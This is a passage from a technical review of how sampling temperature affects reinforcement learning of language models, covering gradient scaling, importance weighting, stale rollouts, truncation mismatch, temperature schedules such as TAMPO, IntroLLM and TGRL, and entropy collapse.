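Temperature affects the chance of a mixed group, one with both passes and failures, only through the pass rate. The same increase in temperature can therefore make mixed groups more likely for one prompt and less likely for another. In a hypothetical example with groups of eight, if a higher temperature lowers an easy prompt's pass rate from 0.98 to 0.85, the chance of a mixed group rises from 0.15 to 0.73. If it lowers a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.005, the chance falls from 0.15 to 0.04.

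The easy prompt splits more often because the model now makes more mistakes on it. Some of these may be reasoning errors that it would also make at temperature 1, only less often, and in that case training on the extra split groups is useful. But if the mistakes are stray tokens, the update mostly lowers the probability of tokens that the model would almost never pick at a lower temperature.

A higher temperature can also help with a hard prompt. Suppose that C is the unusual step that every correct solution needs, rather than a mistake. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes this step 3.5 times as likely. Suppose also that the answer then runs for another 1,000 tokens, and that a single stray token ruins it. If the higher temperature raises the rate of stray tokens from zero to 0.1%, then 37% of the answers that take this step have no stray tokens, and the pass rate still rises by a factor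 of 1.3. At 0.3%, only 5% have none, and the pass rate falls to about a sixth of its original value. So whether a higher temperature helps depends on how many unusual choices a solution needs and how long the rest of it is.

### The gradient at a shared temperature

If the learner temperature equals the sampling temperature $T$, the loss contains the same softmax that produced the text. When the model samples token $a$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

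$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_T(a)}{\partial z_v} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbf{1}[v = a] - \pi_T(v)\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. Suppose the model samples B and its answer gets an advantage of +1. At temperature 1, the gradient is +0.74 for B, −0.71 for A and −0.04 for C. At temperature 2, it is +0.33, −0.27 and −0.06. Heat roughly halves the push on A and B, mainly through the factor $1/T$.

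The sampler and learner both use the logits only after dividing them by $T$. Write $u = z/T$ for these scaled logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective with respect to $z$ is $1/T$ times its gradient with respect to $u$. A step of size $\eta$ in $z$ then moves $u$ by another factor of $1/T$:

$$\Delta u = \frac{\Delta z}{T} = \frac{\eta}{T^2}\,\nabla_u J$$

A plain gradient step at temperature $T$ is equivalent to a step at temperature 1 with the learning rate divided by $T^2$. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, conclude that temperature only rescales training time. At temperature 2, plain gradient ascent takes four times as many steps to cover the same path. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so the learning rate is in effect divided by $T$ instead. Natural gradient methods, which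 measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities, cancel the effect of temperature completely.

Hwang and Hwang study training without known solutions, where rewarding agreement with the majority tends to drive the policy onto a single answer. Their proof also applies to a right-or-wrong reward, since it requires only an objective that depends on the answer probabilities. They ran 64 small simulations at temperatures of 0.6, 1, 1.2 and 2, some with different temperatures for the sampler and the learner. In 62 of them, the policy collapsed onto the same answer, and temperature changed only how long this took.

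In one example, the policy's leading answer exceeded 99.9% probability, measured at temperature 1, after 950 steps of training at temperature 1, 300 steps at 1.2 and 100 steps at 2. The slowdown by $T^2$ applies to the policy at its training temperature, so these counts don't contradict it. If there are two possible answers and the leading one has 97% of the probability at temperature 2, it has 99.9% at temperature 1. A model trained at a high temperature can therefore still vary its answers during training but look fully collapsed when sampled at temperature 1.

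The result assumes a single problem, a separate, freely adjustable logit for each possible answer, and exact gradients, which weight every answer by its probability, however small. In practice, a small group almost never contains a very rare answer, and training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Temperature can then affect the outcome by changing which answers appear. Finite groups also change the speed of training. For a reward based on agreement, Hwang and Hwang find that the average update without GRPO's normalization is $(G-2)/G$ times the exact one, or three quarters of it for a group of eight. Near collapse, more and more groups are unanimous and contribute nothing to the update. Chance differences between groups can also change which answer ends up most probable.

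Temperature also changes the starting point, because $u$ begins at $z/T$, which makes the initial policy flatter when $T$ is above 1. In the table model this doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same answer still wins. But a language model builds its answer from hundreds of tokens, and sampling each one at a high temperature can produce broken answers that the table has no entry for. Hwang and Hwang do not claim that their theory applies to free-form text.

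### Sampling at one temperature and learning at another

When sampler and learner use different temperatures, the usual correction for the off-policy data is to multiply each token's gradient by an *importance weight*, the learner's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. With the sampler at 0.8 and the learner at 1, the example gives:

| Token | Sampler (0.8) | Learner (1) | Weight |
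| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.219 | 0.259 | 1.19 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.035 | 1.96 |

C appears about half as often as the learner would draw it, and each appearance is weighted about double. The average update is correct, but rare tokens with large weights make individual updates noisy. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, C would appear once in 460 draws with a weight of 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common remedy, truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight at a constant. This reduces the noise but adds a small bias. In this example, a cap of 2 would cut C's weight from 16 to 2, an eighth of its proper value.

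The weights correct the gradient for the tokens in the sampled answers but can't change which answers are in the group. As Pan points out, the advantages still come from the rewards of answers drawn at the sampler's temperature.

The weights are also wrong if the system records a probability other than the one used for sampling. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for generating text with language models, records each token's probability before applying the temperature. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it would record 0.035 for C instead of 0.002, and C would get a weight of 1 instead of 16. Pan had to select a different setting to record the probabilities used for sampling.

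Even with the same temperature and model weights, the programs that generate text and train the model compute slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this difference behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 0.5 by 1.24, but a probability of 0.99 by only 1.004. The paper therefore proposes a cap on the importance weight that is tighter for more probable tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, this cap gave the highest average score among the methods compared.

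### Stale rollouts

Generating text is the slowest part of most training runs, so large systems often let the sampler keep using old weights while the learner updates, which makes the rollouts *stale*. Pan tested how long the sampler can go without new weights, and whether a lower sampling temperature extends that limit. In runs of 300 updates, the sampler received new weights every 96, 144, 192 or 288 updates. Each update used 8 answers to each of 16 prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The learner stayed at temperature 1, and importance weights capped at 2 corrected for both the temperature difference and the age of the data.

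When the sampler received new weights every 192 updates and used temperature 1, all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least 80% accuracy and appeared stable for more than 160 updates. By update 190, just before the refresh, their accuracy had dropped to between 32% and 53%. At temperature 0.8, none of three runs dropped, and they ended at 84.8%, 85.7% and 85.9%.

The table compares the alternatives on two of the random seeds. A severe drop means accuracy fell at least 15 points below the run's earlier best.

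| Sampling temperature | Updates between refreshes | Other change | Runs with a severe drop | Accuracy near the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | none | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 0.8 | 96 | none | 0 of 2 | 86.1% |
| 1 | 192 | none | 2 of 2 | 60.5% |
| 0.8 | 192 | none | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 192 | learning rate cut by a quarter | 0 of 2 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 192 | learning rate cut by half | 0 of 2 | 78.9% |

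Pan's explanation is that a cool sampler mostly produces tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability, and these probabilities change more slowly as training goes on. This fits the measured KL divergence between learner and sampler, which after 110 updates was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token with the cool sampler and 0.12 to 0.13 with the other. Lowering the learning rate also prevented the drop, but the model learned less in the same number of updates. One run with both sampler and learner at temperature 0.8 was also stable and ended at 84.3%, which suggests that the benefit comes from the cooler text, not from the gap between the two temperatures.

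With 192 updates between refreshes, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped after about 120 updates at temperature 1 and about 180 at 0.8. From this, Pan predicted that with 144 updates between refreshes, accuracy would drop before a refresh at temperature 1 but not at 0.8. This held for both seeds in the first interval. Final accuracies were 68% and 81% at temperature 1, and 92% and 93% at 0.8. However, accuracy in one of the runs at 0.8 dropped late in the second interval and recovered only after the next refresh.

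Cooling only delays the drop in accuracy. With 288 updates between refreshes, accuracy eventually dropped at every temperature from 0.6 to 1, and 0.7 was hardly better than 1. Without importance weights, all three runs with a fixed temperature of 0.8 collapsed even with 96 updates between refreshes, ending between 3% and 35%. On harder maths problems at the standard learning rate, accuracy was stable at both temperatures, and cooling made no clear difference. These runs all used one family of models and two maths datasets, and a fixed refresh interval is simpler than the mixture of ages in a real system.

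### Cutting off the tail

A simple way to keep unlikely tokens out of text sampled at high temperature is to set their probabilities to zero. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Top-p works poorly at high temperatures if the temperature is applied first. In the example with 100,000 nonsense tokens, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps two tokens at temperature 1 and about 88,500 at temperature 2. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, report that with common methods of this kind, more than 90% of tokens are noise above temperature 2. At temperature 10, the maths accuracy of two models was close to zero with top-k, top-p and the related method min-p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, but at that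 temperature it chooses among them almost at random.

Ding and colleagues' method chooses which tokens to keep before applying the temperature. It sorts the logits, divides each drop between neighboring logits by its position in the list so that drops near the top count more, and cuts at the largest result. In the example, it cuts between C and the nonsense tokens at every temperature, so a higher temperature adds variety among A, B and C without letting in the nonsense tokens. Ding and colleagues tested the method on finished models, not in reinforcement learning.

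During training, truncation creates a mismatch of its own. At temperature 1, top-p with $p = 0.9$ removes C and raises A from 0.705 to 0.731 and B from 0.259 to 0.269. If the learner still uses the full softmax, it gives C a probability of 0.035, although the sampler can never produce it. Suppose every sampled token has the same advantage $c$. The average change in the logits is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\, c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

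where $\mu$ is the sampler's distribution and $\pi$ the learner's. With exact sampling the two are equal and the average change is zero. Here it is $\eta c$ times +0.026 for A, +0.009 for B and −0.035 for C. If $c$ is positive, training sharpens the policy, and if $c$ is negative, it flattens the policy, even though the rewards expressed no preference between tokens.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that this holds for small steps with any sampler that favors likely tokens more than the learner does, such as top-k, top-p or a temperature below 1. Sampling above temperature 1 without truncation reverses the directions, so a positive $c$ raises entropy.

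In GRPO, $c$ can be nonzero even though the advantages sum to zero within a group, because many implementations average over tokens and longer answers have more of them. If four right answers of 500 tokens have an advantage of +1 and four wrong answers of 1,500 tokens have −1, the average advantage per token is −0.5. With a truncated sampler, this negative average flattens the policy.

How training handles answers that reach the length limit can determine whether entropy rises or falls. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, about 30% of answers reached the limit. Entropy rose when these answers were counted as failures, but fell when they were left out of the loss and kept in the group's mean as zeros, because the zeros lowered the mean and left the remaining answers with a positive average advantage. With exact sampling, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

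Importance weights do little to correct the drift caused by truncation. The correct weight for a kept token is its full probability divided by its truncated one, which is 0.965 for both A and B. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule for top-k: the ideal weight equals the total probability of the kept tokens, so it cannot exceed 1. Weighting every sampled token by 0.965 shrinks the drift slightly but doesn't change its direction. No weight can correct for the absence of C, because C is never sampled. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, token-level weights left 98% of the drift in place. A difference in temperature alone is easier to correct, because every token can still be sampled.

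The drift can also reinforce itself. As the policy gets flatter, more probability falls outside the kept set, which widens the gap between sampler and learner and speeds up the flattening. In runs of 100 steps, setting the average advantage per token to zero delayed an entropy explosion but did not prevent it, because the policy still tended to be less certain at positions in wrong answers than in right ones.

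A more complete fix is to store which tokens the sampler kept at each position and have the learner set all other logits to minus infinity before the softmax, so both distributions match again. Wang and colleagues credit this reuse of the sampling mask to DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, while *Stale but Stable* (2026) cites a later model, MAI-Thinking-1, as an example. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a similar idea, restricting the policy to a top-p set taken from a periodically updated copy of the model.

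Wang and colleagues tested the fix on a 9-billion-parameter model, starting from step 20 of an uncorrected run with top-k and top-p sampling. After ten more steps, accuracy on held-out problems was 8.8 points higher with matching token sets than without. The incomplete fix, setting the average advantage to zero, gained 8.2 points, nearly as much over this short run. Neither fix changed accuracy under exact sampling.

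The experiments in *Stale but Stable* avoid the problem by turning truncation off and sampling at temperature 1. This means no mask has to be stored, but the sampler can then draw even the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, and that risk grows as the temperature rises.

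## Which training temperature works, and should it change during training?

Some laboratories have lowered the temperature during training, and others have raised it. DeepSeek-AI sampled at temperature 1 in the first reinforcement learning stage of the final R1 model, then at 0.7 in the second stage, where higher values led to incoherent text. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the report on a large open model from Moonshot AI, also describes a decline for creative writing and complex reasoning. Training starts at a high temperature to find varied strategies, and the temperature then decays so that the final model answers reliably.

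*GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes raising the temperature during training. When the average reward of the rollouts levels off, the team tests the current model on held-out problems at a range of temperatures. The next phase of training then uses the highest temperature at which performance is no more than 1% below the best result.

Part of the disagreement arises because the effect of a temperature depends on the gaps between the logits. Suppose training doubles every gap, so that tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0 now have 6, 4 and 0. Sampling at temperature 2 then gives exactly the probabilities that temperature 1 gave before. If the temperature stays fixed while the policy sharpens, variety falls, and raising it may only hold variety constant. For the same reason, a temperature that suits one model is a poor guide to what suits another.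 *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 training recipe Polaris for the finding that the best temperature differs substantially between base models and between phases of training.

DeepSeek's temperature decrease also came in a different kind of stage, the second stage of R1's training, which added general instructions and, in its last 400 steps, rewards from models of human preference. Garbled sentences matter more for these tasks, because they would spoil a letter written for a user but can pass a maths checker that looks only at the final result.

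The Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 schedules are harder to reconcile, since both apply to reasoning late in training. The Kimi Team lowers the temperature at that point to avoid excess randomness, while the GLM-4.5 Team raises it to encourage exploration. Each schedule worked well enough in a large run, but neither report compares its schedule with a fixed temperature, so evidence for raising or lowering the temperature has to come from smaller experiments.

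### Fixed temperatures compared

Three papers that propose new methods include ordinary GRPO runs at several fixed temperatures as baselines. Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on the MATH training set with groups of eight. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, trained two larger Qwen3 models with groups of four. The table gives average accuracy on five or six maths benchmarks. These averages are comparable only within a column.

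| Training temperature | Zhou and colleagues, 1.7B | Zhou and colleagues, 4B | Dang and colleagues, 1.5B | Lin and colleagues, 14B | Lin and colleagues, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 13.2 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| 0.3 | | | | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| 0.6 | 27.7 | 37.6 | | | |
| 0.9 | | | 42.0 | | |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 38.5 | | | |
| 1.2 | 29.4 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 | | | 42.6 | | |

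The highest temperature tested scored best in every column, but the differences are small. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 added 0.5 points on the 14B model, compared with about six points from training itself. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, and some of the spread may reflect learning speed, since temperature rescales training time.

The studies also differ in test temperature. Lin and colleagues tested every model at 0.6 and Dang and colleagues at 1, while Zhou and colleagues tested each model with the temperature strategy used to train it. Their columns therefore don't separate the effect of training at 1.2 from the effect of testing at 1.2.

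Training at a higher temperature also did not reliably increase the share of problems a model could solve within eight attempts (pass@8). For the 1.7B model, pass@8 on three benchmarks was 57.7% after training at 0.6, 56.1% at 1.0 and 59.6% at 1.2. For the 4B model, all three values were between 68.0% and 68.4%.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve programming problems at different temperatures, with answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. They measured diversity as the number of distinct four-token sequences in eight answers to the same problem, divided by the total number of four-token sequences in those answers. When the temperature was held fixed, this ratio fell during training and settled near the same value at each temperature. If a run started below that value because its temperature was too low, diversity kept falling and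 training failed.

Li and colleagues report that a temperature of 0.6, long a standard setting, can cause this failure, while Qwen3 trained stably even at 1.8 with little effect on its final results. They also found that the highest stable temperature rises during training, as the logit argument predicts for a policy that is becoming sharper. They recommend choosing a temperature based on the model's initial diversity, high enough to prevent a continuous decline in diversity but low enough to avoid violent swings.

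Training at a low temperature does not always fail. The maths runs at 0.6 more than doubled the 1.7B model's accuracy, and Lin and colleagues' runs at 0.3 also improved on the starting models. The failure at 0.6 may depend on the task, the starting model or the length of the run. The diversity measure is also flawed, because stray tokens create new four-token sequences just as new ideas do. Li and colleagues plot their temperature results as curves but give no final scores in the text, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

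### Changing the temperature from step to step

In the same coding experiments, a schedule that started at a low temperature and switched to a high one did better than any fixed temperature. The proposed explanation is that the low-temperature stage reduces the diversity with which the high-temperature stage begins. GLM-4.5 also went from low to high, while Kimi K2 used the opposite order.

Li and colleagues report that the temperature must be switched in stages. Continuous changes affected stability, and even a brief rise or fall over a few steps could permanently change diversity. Dang and colleagues raised the temperature linearly from 0.9 to 1.5 over 200 steps, and training did not break down. Average pass@1 was 42.8%, slightly higher than with any fixed temperature, but pass@8 was 59.7%, lower than with any of them.

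A temperature schedule has to be set in advance. Dang and colleagues' TAMPO (temperature adaptive meta policy optimization) instead learns a probability distribution over ten candidate temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and draws one for each training step. It scores all ten without generating extra answers, because an answer's probability at any temperature can be computed from the same logits.

Suppose an answer has 20 positions, and the tokens A, B and C have logits of 3, 2 and 0 at each one. An answer with 13 As, six Bs and one C has its highest probability at a temperature of about 1.2, while one with 15 As and five Bs has its highest probability at about 0.75. Dang and colleagues prove that an answer's probability has only one such peak. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, TAMPO shifts its distribution over temperatures towards 1.2 and away from 0.75.

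For each rollout, TAMPO divides one unit of weight among the candidate temperatures according to how likely each makes the rollout, then multiplies these weights by the rollout's advantage. It averages the results over each batch and keeps a running average across batches, in which each new batch counts for 5%. It then rescales the averages so that the worst temperature gets zero, which gives the new distribution. It picks the next temperature from the most probable candidates, which together hold 70% of the probability. In the reported run, TAMPO chose temperatures around 1.3 after a warm-up at 1, and the average temperature then drifted downwards.

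The score can only be calculated from answers the model has already sampled, so a temperature doesn't score higher if it would produce a solution that is missing from the whole batch.

TAMPO averaged 44.5% pass@1 and 63.8% pass@8 across five benchmarks, compared with 42.6% and 62.1% for the best fixed temperature, 1.5. More than half of the pass@1 gain came from one benchmark. Changing TAMPO's own settings affected pass@1 more than changing the fixed temperature did. Always choosing the top-scoring temperature gave 40.9%, below every fixed temperature, and weighting new batches at 1% gave 41.6%.

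Later comparisons of TAMPO with GRPO by other groups are mixed. Lin and colleagues measured 68.0% for TAMPO and 67.0% for GRPO on a 14B model. Zhou and colleagues found that TAMPO scored 1.1 and 0.8 points lower than plain GRPO at temperature 1.2 on their two models.

### Changing the temperature within one answer

Stray tokens suggest a reason to raise the temperature for only part of an answer. In the earlier example, with a stray-token rate of 0.1%, 37% of answers had no stray tokens after 1,000 tokens sampled at high temperature. If only the first 100 tokens were sampled that way, 90% would have none. Exploratory annealed decoding, from *Let It Calm* (2025), starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it steadily, on the view that the opening tokens determine the approach and the later ones mostly follow from it. Zhou and colleagues tested a version that lowers the temperature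 from 1.2 to 0.1. It averaged 29.41% and 39.66% on their two models, practically the same as the 29.36% and 39.60% with a constant temperature of 1.2.

A fixed decline in temperature suits responses whose important choices come early, but a model may also change its approach halfway through a response. Other methods set the temperature by token type. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) uses a higher temperature for reasoning tokens and a lower one for tokens that state knowledge. The system has to classify each position before it samples the token, for instance by comparing the entropy of the next-token distribution with a threshold. Such a rule does not adjust to whether the higher temperature leads to better answers.

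IntroLLM, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses the reward to learn when to change the temperature and what value to set. It attaches a small network to the model's last layer. Before each token, the network takes the model's internal state as input and outputs three numbers. The first is the probability of changing the temperature. The other two determine the shape of a distribution from which the network draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5 if it makes a change. The model then samples its token at the current temperature, and the system records both choices.

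After scoring the answers, training updates the language model and the small network in turn, using the same advantages for both. The language model's update computes each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it. The small network's update makes the temperature choices in better-than-average answers more likely.

The learned temperatures rise with the difficulty of the problem and tend to fall over the course of an answer, with peaks at words such as "assume" and "consider". Accuracy averaged 30.5% and 40.9% on the two models, about 1.1 and 1.3 points above the best alternative. On three benchmarks, choosing one temperature per prompt lowered the average by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger, and drawing a new temperature at every token lowered it by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively.

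IntroLLM had a larger lead in pass@8 on the 4B model, 73.5% against 69.2% for TAMPO, but on two of the three benchmarks in this average, the lead is only two problems each. The small network also stays active at test time, so the results combine whatever the model learned from better exploration with the direct benefit of well-chosen temperatures during the test, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Training with IntroLLM took 3 hours 29 minutes, compared with 3 hours 5 minutes for GRPO.

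### Putting the heat into the weights

All of these methods raise the temperature only at sampling time and leave the model's underlying distribution unchanged. *Reheating* a policy trains its weights to reproduce the higher-temperature distribution, so that the model's output becomes more varied at temperature 1.

The procedure is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to match the output probabilities of another. A frozen copy of the policy generates text and computes $\text{softmax}(z/T)$ at each position, where $z$ is its logits. A second copy is trained until its softmax at temperature 1 matches these probabilities. If the match is perfect, the new logits are $z/T$, up to an additive constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, and reinforcement learning continues from there. If the model's logits are a linear function of its last hidden state, dividing the final layer's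 weights by $T$ gives the same result without training, provided no other part of the model shares those weights. Distillation is useful when the temperature change should be selective, for example when the target excludes unlikely tokens or covers only some positions.

Like sampling at a high temperature, uniform reheating makes the tail of unlikely tokens more probable. The temperatures of repeated rounds multiply, so two rounds at 1.2 are equivalent to one at 1.44. In the earlier example with 100,000 nonsense tokens, the first round would raise their combined probability from 0.1% to 2% and the second would raise it to 19%, unless the training in between pushed it back down. As with an entropy bonus, the change stays in the model after training.

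### Hot and cool answers in one group

A single temperature per group gives no direct information on whether that temperature helped on that prompt. TGRL (temperature-grouped reinforcement learning), which Lin and colleagues published in September 2026, puts both kinds of answer into the same group. After 20 ordinary GRPO steps at the high temperature, each step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the model writes one answer at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2.
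2. A checker scores all four, and each answer gets the usual GRPO advantage within the group of four.
3. The cool answer's advantage is then set to zero. It has influenced the mean and standard deviation, but the model doesn't train on it.
4. For the hot answers, a weight on each token concentrates the advantage where temperature makes the most difference, and a clipped update follows.

The average reward of the hot answers minus that of the cool one is the estimated *exploration gain*, $\Delta R$. With $n_0$ cool answers in a group of $n$, the advantage of hot answer $i$ splits into two parts:

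$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}_{\text{hot}}}{\sigma} + \frac{n_0}{n}\cdot\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma}$$

The first part ranks the hot answers against one another, and the second moves them all up or down together. Suppose one hot answer is right and two are wrong. If the cool answer is wrong, $\Delta R$ is +0.33, and the advantage is +1.73 for the right hot answer and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If the cool answer is right, $\Delta R$ is −0.67, and those advantages become +1 and −1.

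The estimated gain from changing the temperature is very noisy for a single prompt. If the pass rate is 0.5 at both temperatures, the true gain is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58.

The shared shift leaves the average update unchanged, because the cool answer's reward doesn't depend on which hot answers the model draws and so works as a baseline in Williams's sense. If TGRL didn't divide by $\sigma$, average over answers of different lengths or weight tokens, its average update would point in the same direction as GRPO's at temperature 1.2. The cool answer can still make individual updates less noisy, and it provides a signal when the three hot answers agree with one another but not with it.

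#### Token credit by divergence

The token weights differ more from GRPO. At each position of a hot answer, TGRL uses the model's logits to compute the next-token distribution at temperatures 0.3 and 1.2. It then measures the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence $J$, their average KL divergence from their midpoint. $J$ is zero if the distributions are identical and at most 0.69.

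For the three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the favorite has a probability of 0.97 at temperature 0.3 and 0.66 at 1.2, and $J$ is 0.09. Where one token leads two others by 10, both temperatures nearly always choose it, and $J$ is about 0.0002. The weight of a token is

$$w_t = \frac{\log(1 + J_t/\bar{J})}{\text{average of } \log(1 + J_s/\bar{J}) \text{ over the answer}}$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the answer's mean divergence. (The method also adds a small constant to both divergences to avoid dividing by zero.) If a tenth of an answer's positions are of the first kind and the rest of the second, that tenth gets about 92% of the credit.

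Lin and colleagues prove that switching temperature at one position can change the expected reward, scaled between 0 and 1, by at most $\sqrt{2J}$, where $J$ is the divergence between the token distributions at the two temperatures. For $J = 0.09$ the limit is 0.42. This justifies ignoring positions where $J$ is tiny, but a large $J$ doesn't show that a decision mattered, because the actual effect could still be zero. $J$ also doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. If two tokens are exactly tied and all others are negligible, both temperatures give each about half the probability, so the position gets almost no credit even though the model is as unsure between the two as it can be.

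To test the weights, Lin and colleagues took correct answers sampled at high temperature, replaced a short span in each with the tokens preferred at temperature 0.3, and let the model continue. The answer became wrong in 12.1% of cases for spans with high divergence, 11.6% for spans where the top two tokens were close, 8.7% for random spans and 7.6% for spans with high entropy. Each of the three selected types was tested on 224 answers, so the first two differ by only one answer, and even the lead over random spans could be due to chance.

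#### Results and comparisons

On maths, TGRL had the best average at both main model sizes. It scored 69.4% on the 14B model and 70.2% on the 32B model, compared with 68.0% and 68.6% for DAPO, the strongest standard method. On programming tasks, TGRL raised a 4B model's pass@16 on LiveCodeBench to 62.1%, 4.4 points above the best alternative, but its average accuracy was only 0.4 points ahead. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, TGRL succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 80.4% for PPO. It did much better than PPO on tasks with two objects but much worse on tasks that involve heating or cooling an object.

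The 14B experiments also compare TGRL with an entropy bonus and with TAMPO's learned schedule:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO at 0.3 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 66.5 |
| GRPO at 1.2 | 57.5 | 45.4 | 67.0 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, λ = 0.0001 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 67.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, λ = 0.001 | 57.1 | 47.7 | 66.7 |
| TAMPO | 63.3 | 47.1 | 68.0 |
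| TGRL, equal credit for all tokens | 61.0 | 46.9 | 68.2 |
| TGRL | 63.4 | 49.4 | 69.4 |

Grouping answers sampled at high and low temperatures adds 1.2 points over GRPO at temperature 1.2, and the token weights add another 1.2. Lin and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus and a schedule fall short because both apply the same pressure to every prompt, whether or not exploration helps. But on AIME 2024, the smaller entropy bonus, TAMPO and TGRL score within 0.2 points of one another. About two thirds of TGRL's lead over TAMPO comes from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. In a separate test with eight answers per prompt, TGRL beat GRPO on that benchmark by 0.2 points. The entropy-bonus comparison tried only two coefficients, a factor of ten apart, so a better-tuned bonus might have narrowed the gap.

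The temperature sweep used a 4B model and varied the hot temperature while keeping the cool one at 0.3. The score is the sum of the accuracies on AIME 2024 and 2025, so the maximum is 2.

| Hot temperature | Best score | Step of best score | Score at step 150 | Average over the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.808 | 130 | 0.758 | 0.698 |
| 1.0 | 0.942 | 140 | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 1.2 | 0.963 | 70 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
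| 1.4 | 0.923 | 50 | 0.900 | 0.846 |
| 1.6 | 0.975 | 140 | 0.948 | 0.814 |

In the sweep by Lin and colleagues, only a temperature of 0.8 was clearly worse. The model learned fastest at 1.2, which is why they chose it, but its peak and final scores were highest at 1.6. All five runs kept the low-temperature answer, so the sweep can't separate the effect of the gap between the two temperatures, which Lin and colleagues consider decisive, from the effect of how high the hotter one is.

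The mix of temperatures within a group mattered more than expected. The average was 69.4% with one low-temperature and three high-temperature answers, 67.1% with two of each, and 68.1% with three low and one high. The even split did about as well as plain GRPO, and the theory does not predict that it should be the worst of the three. Doubling the group to two low and six high answers gave 69.1%, no better than the group of four with the same ratio.

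Chance differences between training runs could produce a pattern like this, and the maths experiments don't measure them. Lin and colleagues repeated the evaluation of TGRL and GRPO with five random seeds, which captures only the random variation in sampling test answers. On the 14B model, TGRL led GRPO by 6.9 points on AIME 2024 and 5.5 on AIME 2025. On the 32B model, its lead on AIME 2025 was 3.0 points, down from 6.8 in the main results. Lin and colleagues describe the gaps as consistently larger than the spread, but this one is smaller than TGRL's standard deviation of 3.3.

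The choice of settings also favors TGRL somewhat. Lin and colleagues used AIME scores to pick checkpoints for all methods and to choose TGRL's hot temperature, but both AIME sets count towards the reported average. They also used all six test benchmarks to compare ways of splitting the group.

TGRL's claimed speedup is also approximate. It reached the target accuracy of 0.905 after 6.4 hours and DAPO after 10.0, a saving of 36%. But accuracy was measured only at intervals, and DAPO's first measurement above the target was already 0.952, so it may have reached 0.905 well before the 10-hour mark.

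## Why does entropy fall as training succeeds?

Training sharpens the policy, so a fixed sampling temperature produces less and less variety over a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the policy entropy of an agent trained to use search fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Entropy falls because of how policy-gradient updates affect tokens that are already likely, even though a reward for correct answers doesn't explicitly favor lower entropy.

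### The covariance result

Take a single position in the text, and suppose that every possible token has its own freely adjustable logit there. Let $A(a)$ be the average advantage of answers that continue with token $a$. An average policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the token's logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. Raising a logit lowers entropy if the token's log-probability is above the policy's average, and raises entropy if it is below. Adding up these effects over the vocabulary gives

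$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big) = -\eta\sum_a \pi(a)^2 A(a)\,\big[\log\pi(a) + H\big]$$

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that entropy falls when the covariance between tokens' likelihood and advantage is positive, meaning that likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. *CE-GPPO* (2025) lists the assumptions: a separate logit for each token in each state, a step small enough for a linear approximation, and advantages that average to zero.

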